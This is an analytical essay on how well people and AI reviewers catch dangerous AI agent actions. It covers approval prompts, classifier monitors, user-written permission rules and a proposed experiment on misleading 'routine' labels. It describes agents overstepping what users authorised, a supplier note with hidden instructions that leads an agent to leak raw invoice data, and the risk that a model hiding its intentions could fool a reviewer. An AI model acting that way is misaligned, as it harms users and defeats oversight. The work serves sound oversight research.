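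Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.120* (2026) took a different approach by adding an experimental risk badge to the approval prompt. An AI writes the badge, which reads "Safe", "Caution" or "Review carefully", and a one-sentence summary of what the command does, to help people decide quickly whether it is "worth a closer look". A green "Safe" on a harmful command would be false reassurance. The label covers commands that only read files or print output, which could include printing a file of passwords. Microsoft's announcement includes no figures on how often the badge is wrong or whether it changes what people approve.

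### A second model that decides in the person's place

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read and edit certain files without approval. It needs approval to do anything outside, such as connecting to a new website. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, the relevant commands and their results, and the proposed action. It then approves or denies the action and explains why.

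After a denial, the first agent receives the rationale and an instruction to find a safer way or stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the work after three denials in a row. A user can override a denial for one retry, but the reviewer assesses that retry too and may refuse again. The rationale is therefore a risk explanation that goes mostly to another program, and the person sees only a few of the requests.

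Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, use a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how few interrupt a person when an automated reviewer handles approvals. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of the actions without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

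If the reviewer wrongly approves an action, no person sees the request before it runs, so dR in the break-even formula is zero. This can still be safer than human approval if the reviewer misses fewer harmful actions than people do. On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of the risky, unwanted actions that an overeager agent attempted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

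They give reviewer fatigue as one reason for replacing human approval, but their tests don't include people reviewing the same dangerous actions, a comparison that Anthropic did run.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

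The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, the model that decides which actions to block. The testers caught 13.6% and the classifier caught 89%. Readers can calculate how often the two agreed from the published counts.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
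| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, and the break-even formula can mislead when that happens. It also limits how much a second check by a person could add. If these testers had reviewed every command after the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The gain might be even smaller in practice, because people who know that software has already checked a command may look less carefully.

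Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits **approval fatigue**, the tendency to stop examining requests closely after answering many of them. However, most of these testers missed the danger even early in a session, whereas the simulated reviewer in Turan's model makes no mistakes until tired.

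The later fall could have causes other than tiredness. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has reason to expect the next one to be harmless, as with the low-prevalence effect in visual search. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Anthropic doesn't state whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

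Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are probably harmless and deserve approval, just as many overrides of drug alerts are correct. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read and object to some of what it proposes. But the 39% doesn't show that people are good at spotting danger in plans, because a user can reject a plan when they prefer another way to do the work.

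Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the approval prompts. To know what its approval system achieves, a firm has to count these sessions as well as the answers people give.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. In its experiment, participants also had little to lose by approving commands that everyone should refuse, because the files weren't theirs. They might have read more carefully on a computer that held their own work, but knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful than usual.

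The classifier's 89% also applies only to these commands. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave it 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions, so attentive users do stop some actions of this kind.

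The same post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews each action by hand. In August the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice fits the experiment if people look harder when they know a decision matters, but the testers' results give no evidence that they do.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

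No tester saw a risk label, so the 13.6% is an estimate of d0. False reassurance therefore has much less room to do harm here than in Bernstein's X-ray study, where radiologists caught 97% of the cancers unaided. A wrong "routine" label could lower the testers' catch rate by at most 13.6 percentage points. Even if it lowered the rate to zero, and a correct "dangerous" label raised it to only 50%, the labeller would still help on balance unless it missed more than 73% of the dangerous commands. Where people rarely look, a correct warning can raise the catch rate far more than a wrong "routine" label can lower it, provided people respond to the warning.

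### Out-of-scope actions and users' own rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans who don't write software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

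One group had to approve or deny every action. For a second group, a model had screened the actions in advance, allowing eight and sending ten to the participant, including all seven that were out of scope. A third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. All the prompts described the action in plain language without recommending an answer.

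| | Every action shown | Model screened first | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions approved at the prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Out-of-scope actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

With the model's screening, seven of the ten prompts participants saw concerned out-of-scope actions, compared with seven of 18 for people who saw everything. Yet participants with screening did not approve fewer of those actions. The difference between 40.3% and 46.1% is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that people treated a prompt as a warning just because a model had flagged the action. The model caught all seven out-of-scope actions, so the experiment didn't test what happens when screening misses one.

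People with their own rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, which removed many of those most likely to refuse. The 66.8% therefore may not mean that writing rules made people less careful at the prompt. In the case of reading private messages, ten of the 35 participants had chosen "never" for private information, so the software blocked the action without asking them. Two had chosen "allow". The other 23 saw the prompt and 17 of them approved, or 74%, compared with 35% when every participant saw it. If the ten would have refused and the two would have agreed, the rate for the whole group would have been 54%.

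The difference in which actions finally went ahead is better evidence, because it includes actions that rules allowed or blocked automatically. After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who saw every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan assigned the first participants at random and later recruited more for the rules group alone, but leaving out those later recruits gave a similar result. But the groups also differed in how many prompts they saw and when they made their decisions, so the experiment can't explain why the rules protected people less.

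Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt. They may have felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's data can't test this. Ratings of control were high in all three groups, so a firm can't judge whether an approval system works by how much control employees feel they have.

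Out-of-scope actions can also be harmless. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the help. Other approvals are harder to defend. Participants in the rules group had said beforehand that the assistant should never take certain actions, but they approved 24 of the 56 that later appeared in a prompt.

### Showing what an action would complete

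Some requests look acceptable until the overseer knows what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent whose user allows it to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv" and asking to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's restriction.

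The proposed interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps and the pending one. Above the decision buttons, the overseer reads that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the auditor. This statement links to the recorded steps behind it, and the user's original restriction appears at the top of the screen. The interface doesn't label the action safe or dangerous, so overseers have to judge that themselves.

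In the study, published in November 2026, 80 unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. The full log contained the same facts as the ledger but listed them in time order.

| | Bare prompt | Exact action details | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
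| Benign requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the evidence. Organising it into a statement was associated with a further 7.9-percentage-point fall in unsafe approvals after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so the ledger may be no better than the log. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

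People with more information also refused more benign requests. But the refusal rate for unsafe requests was 31 points higher with the ledger than with the bare prompt, compared with only six points higher for benign requests, so participants weren't simply refusing more of everything.

The ledger's drawbacks look larger when harm is rare. At these rates, if 100 of the firm's 10,000 requests are harmful, reviewers would catch about 31 more of them with the ledger than with the bare prompt. They would also needlessly refuse nearly 580 more requests, and would spend about 47 more hours reading if every decision took 17 seconds longer. That is roughly 19 needless refusals and an hour and a half of reading for each extra catch, which may be worthwhile for payments or permanent deletions, but hardly for thumbnail caches. The rates might also change, since Hossain and colleagues expect habit to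 become the main danger when violations are rare.

### An "unknown" verdict

The software behind the ledger can also label requests by itself as "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its record of where a file came from is incomplete. A labeller with only the first two labels would have to treat such a request as either safe or dangerous.

Hossain and colleagues tested this software on 120 violations and 120 benign requests, without human participants. It flagged 107 of the violations, returned "unknown" for six and wrongly allowed seven. If it had treated missing evidence as a sign of safety, it would have wrongly allowed 13. It raised five false alarms on the benign requests and returned "unknown" for two.

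Three quarters of the "unknown" verdicts concerned violations, but only because half the requests in the test were violations. If 1% of requests were violations and the rates stayed the same, only about 3% of the "unknown" verdicts would concern violations, and an overseer could learn to approve those requests without checking. Blocking every "unknown" request automatically also stops some benign work. When the researchers removed part of the software's record, this policy reduced the share of benign tasks that the agent completed to 76.7%.

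Hossain and colleagues suggest passing the uncertain requests to a person and stating which evidence is missing. For the deletion of "archive_old", the prompt might read "could not check whether these files exist elsewhere", which tells the employee what to look for. Their volunteers never saw a verdict, so the predicted benefit to people is untested.

A labeller can itself trust reassurances from its tools too easily. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested AI models that look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program. When notes falsely claimed that a missing safeguard was present, detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. Notes falsely claiming that an existing safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models usually looked for the safeguard and found it. One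 model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, though two of the 11 model configurations did not show this difference. Having a model check each note separately beforehand raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and could have been chance. These results are about AI models, not people, but such models may write the label that a person reads. A tool's wrong "no problem found" could then reach the overseer as a confident "routine" that a second system appears to have confirmed.

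Every consequence statement that the ledger's volunteers read was correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias their design is meant to reduce. They call for a study that shows people wrong or incomplete summaries and measures whether they notice.

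## An experiment that would compare the errors directly

Nobody seems to have published the study that Hossain and colleagues call for, or any other experiment in which overseers of AI agents see "routine" labels that are deliberately wrong. In the closest published work, people received faulty code that had passed its automatic checks.

### Faulty code that passed its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. On two others, the code had a hidden defect but passed the checks that participants had to run before handing it over. On the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

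Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. A passed check is similar to a "routine" label, but every task had checks, so the study can't show how many defects people would have found without the checks.

### Five conditions

A direct test could have each participant review 300 requests from a simulated agent, 12 of them harmful. The labeller would raise an alarm on six of the harmful requests and miss the other six. Each group of participants would see something different on the requests without an alarm.

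| Group | What appears on a request without an alarm | What the group helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing, and no labeller is running | How many harmful requests people catch alone |
| Silent aid | Nothing | Whether an aid's silence makes people miss more than they would alone |
| Bare label | "Routine" | Whether the word does more harm than silence |
| Label with evidence | "Routine: every file also exists in invoices_backup", with a link to that folder | Whether a reason that people can check reduces the harm |
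| "Not assessed" | "Not assessed" | Whether silence does harm because people take it as an all-clear |

The four labellers raise alarms on the same requests, so the blank, the word "routine" and the words "not assessed" predict harm equally well. Any difference in the catch rate therefore comes from the message. If people miss harmful requests because they read silence as approval, "not assessed" should bring the catch rate back towards that of the group with no aid. If it doesn't, having an aid may be enough to make people less watchful.

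The label with evidence combines a reason and a way to check it, so this design can't separate their effects. Separating them would require another group that gets the reason without the link.

Half of each aided group would use a labeller that raises three false alarms, and the other half would use one that raises 34, making nine groups including the no-aid group. Both labellers would raise six true alarms, so about two thirds of the alarms would be real with the first and 15% with the second, much as in the example with 10,000 deletion requests. Researchers could then see whether frequent false alarms make people ignore true ones, and whether they change how carefully people check everything else.

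### Choosing the requests

Harmful and harmless requests should come in matched pairs. For example, two requests to delete "archive_old" can look identical in the prompt, although one folder holds the only copy of the invoices and the other has a backup. Calling the first request "routine" would be false reassurance, and calling the second "dangerous" would be a false alarm, but both labels take the same effort to check. Each participant would see only one request from each pair.

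Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment that used the same idea. Teachers in Greece saw student work with a wrong grade, either too harsh or too lenient, and were told that a colleague or an AI had set the grade. They corrected lenient grades about equally often for both sources, but they corrected harsh grades less often when they thought an AI had set them. The student work was the same for both sources, so its difficulty can't explain the difference.

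The harmful requests also need to be ones that people can catch. In Li, Dai and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an AI agent was deceiving them. If so few people catch the harmful requests unaided, even a very misleading label could hardly lower the catch rate. Researchers could run a pilot without an aid and keep the requests that about half of people catch. They should also vary which six of the 12 the labeller misses, so that those requests are no harder for people to catch than the ones it flags.

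Most labels must be right, or participants will learn to ignore them. The first 50 requests should contain no misses, so that people have time to develop some trust. In this design, about one "routine" label in 45 is wrong, compared with one in 940 in the deletion example, so the experiment would probably understate how much people trust a good labeller at work.

Making harmful requests rarer would make the task too long. The volunteers with the simplest prompt in Hossain's study took about 16 seconds per decision, and at that speed 300 requests take 80 minutes. If only 1% of requests were harmful, a participant would have to review 1,200 to still see 12 harmful ones, which would take more than five hours.

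### How many people it takes

Suppose people catch 35% of the missed harmful requests when the aid is silent and 20% when it prints "routine". The number of decisions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 136

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

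The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but six decisions by the same person are not, because someone who checks one folder will probably check others. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2

Each group then needs 272 decisions, or about 46 people making six each. Nine groups need 414 people.

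The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot. If it is 0.4, each group needs 68 people. If the true catch rates are 20% and 27.5%, which is half the assumed difference, each group needs 168. Testing three comparisons instead of one also raises the chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance threshold among them corrects for this, but increases the number of people needed per group from 46 to 61.

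The experiment could also test whether frequent false alarms change the gap between silence and "routine". It would need about 92 people per group to detect a 15-point change in that gap, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four groups instead of two.

### Why repeated tests can put people on guard

Showing each person six missed requests saves money, but someone who catches the first may look harder for the rest. In Dissanayake's study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the next three. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but participants had also just seen that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

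Such caution may fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when they did one task with correct code in between. The samples are small, but the difference is a reason to leave long gaps between the critical requests.

Repeated tests can also exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose more people catch the first harmful request with a silent aid than with a "routine" label. More people in the silent group are then on guard for the second, so the gap widens even if the label's own effect stays the same. Researchers should report results for the first harmful request separately, although with 46 people per group, those results alone would give only about a 37% chance of detecting the 15-point difference.

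The cleanest solution is to give each person one critical request, as Anthropic did by swapping the text of a single prompt. That requires 136 people per group, or 1,224 in total, not many more than the 1,053 testers Anthropic hired.

People who expect threats can catch a much larger share of them than those testers, who caught 13.6%. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) reports on a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands. About a third of the commands were threats, and players caught two thirds of them. The commands differed from Anthropic's, so expecting threats may not be the only reason the players did better, but a test presented as a security game can't show how people behave at work.

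### What to record

The main results are the catch rate and the share of harmless requests that people block. The software should also log which details each person opened and how long they took to decide.

More elaborate sensors may not add much. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements and heart activity, but neither reliably distinguished people who fixed a hidden defect from those who missed it. Time spent on the task was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair.

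An overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a problem, but researchers should still record it, because an overseer who is confident in a wrong approval has no reason to ask a colleague. Asking about confidence after every request could make overseers more careful, so researchers should ask only after a random few.

The experiment should also measure how participants behave after learning of an error. For example, all six missed requests could come among the first 270, after which half the participants learn that they approved something harmful. The last 30 requests would show whether those people open more folders, and how long the change lasts.

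At the end of Yan's experiment, participants saw a list of the actions that had gone ahead and marked each as fine, unwanted or uncertain. The same step would help here by separating people who overlooked a harmful action from people who understood it and didn't mind.

### Separating a failure to look from discounting

The same fall in the catch rate can have different causes. Suppose that without an aid, half the participants open the folder and 80% of those refuse the deletion, while everyone else approves it. The catch rate is 40%. With a wrong "routine" label, it falls to 16%. If only 20% open the folder and 80% of them still refuse, the label has stopped some people from looking. If half still open it but only 32% of them refuse, the label has led some people to discount what they found.

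Real results will be harder to interpret, because the few people who open a folder marked "routine" may be unusually suspicious and so refuse more often than people who open it without a label. To avoid this problem, the prompt could list the folder's contents for a random half of the critical requests. Participants would then have the evidence in front of them even if they wouldn't have opened the folder. If "routine" still lowers the catch rate on those requests by as much as on the others, a reluctance to open folders can't be the reason. With three critical requests of each kind per person, this comparison needs about 64 people per group.

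Some participants may still skip the list. Researchers could ask at the end what the folder contained. Someone who approved the deletion but remembers the invoices had evidently seen them. Memory alone is not reliable evidence, however, as shown by the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that never appeared.

The log also has to distinguish useful checks from useless ones. Some of Dissanayake's participants ran generic tests that could not have revealed the defect, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it. An employee who opens three folders but not "archive_old" has made an effort but has not checked the request.

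### Test items at airport security

An experiment lasts an hour or two, but a labeller may be in use for years, so firms could adapt **threat image projection** (TIP), which airports have long used to monitor their staff. TIP adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the planted image. TIP is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect as well as measure performance. Under EU rules, a screener who misses too many planted items must retrain.

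TIP scores are a reasonable measure if there are enough of them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted items seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, so 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. That is enough for a first indication, but for decisions that affect a person's job, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By their formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 items per screener, and 0.9 would take about 390.

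The scores also predicted how well screeners did in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and no correlation in another. But Buser's study had no comparison group working without TIP, so it doesn't show that planted items help screeners find more real threats.

Planted items also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images to which software had added a threat. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat was added to loose items in a tray and 8% when it was added to a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws could score well on the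 tests while missing real weapons.

A firm could plant 100 harmful requests among 10,000 real ones, changing only the text of each prompt so that nothing dangerous can run. It could mark a random half of the 100 "routine" and leave the others blank. If staff caught half of the 100, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the firm would need several times as many planted requests to compare the two halves precisely. It would also have to switch the labeller off for some periods, and tell staff so, to find out how they perform without it.

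### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for any workplace that uses AI advice. In a **reliance drill**, an organisation secretly adds a mistake to the advice and records whether the user rejects it. The paper compares these drills to the fake scam emails that many companies send their own staff.

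The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to add, then assesses the risk, runs the drill, looks for unintended harm and helps those who failed. In one example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients and puts a small medical error into one draft in a thousand. The system blocks these emails so no patient receives one. For work such as controlling nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

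They present no evidence that drills work. They suggest a trial with about 150 medical students, who would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. Dissanayake found that people caught more defects after seeing their earlier results, which gives some reason to hope that drills would help. But the findings also suggest that the effect of an occasional reminder might wear off quickly.

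One error in a thousand emails is too few to judge an individual. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would meet a drill about once a month and would need eight years to meet 100 of them. The firm could still combine results across its staff to estimate how often people miss such errors.

Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would solve better alone. A failed drill is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance if the user would have missed the same mistake without AI. An employee who refuses every request would pass every drill, so a firm also has to count wrongly refused requests. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make people too sceptical of good advice, or anxious about being tricked, and recommend explaining each drill afterwards.

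### Mistakes in interpreting the results

Researchers should not report overall accuracy alone, because someone who approved all 300 requests would be right 96% of the time.

Researchers also need the group with no aid to tell whether the label makes people worse than they would be alone. If people catch 35% of the missed requests after silence and 20% after "routine", the label has done so only if people with no aid catch more than 20%.

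Treating every decision as independent makes results look more certain than they are. In the proposed design, 46 people make 276 critical decisions, but these contain only about as much information as 138 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis of 960 decisions by 80 people.

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be important. In Hossain's study, after adjustment, the approval rate for harmless requests was 1.7 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. Hossain and colleagues therefore did not conclude that the ledger kept approvals within five points of the log. Researchers who want to show that "routine" is no worse than silence should decide beforehand on the largest difference they would ignore, and recruit enough people to rule out a larger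 one.

Automatic scoring can also make an effect appear where there is none. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested whether telling a language model to disclose what it could not see would stop it from wrongly describing dangerous weather as calm. False reassurance appeared to fall from 21.7% to 5.8% when a program scored the answers by searching for certain phrases. People who read the answers found no reduction. They identified 57 false reassurances, of which the program had caught only four.

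A language model can do this kind of scoring better, but only if the categories are broad. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a model classified how people responded to warnings beside a chatbot's answers. Its agreement with human readers was 60% for detailed categories, such as asking for a source or challenging the answer, and 87% once the researchers combined these into "direct scrutiny". An experiment on risk labels would face the same problem if it used a model to judge from participants' comments whether they had really checked a request.
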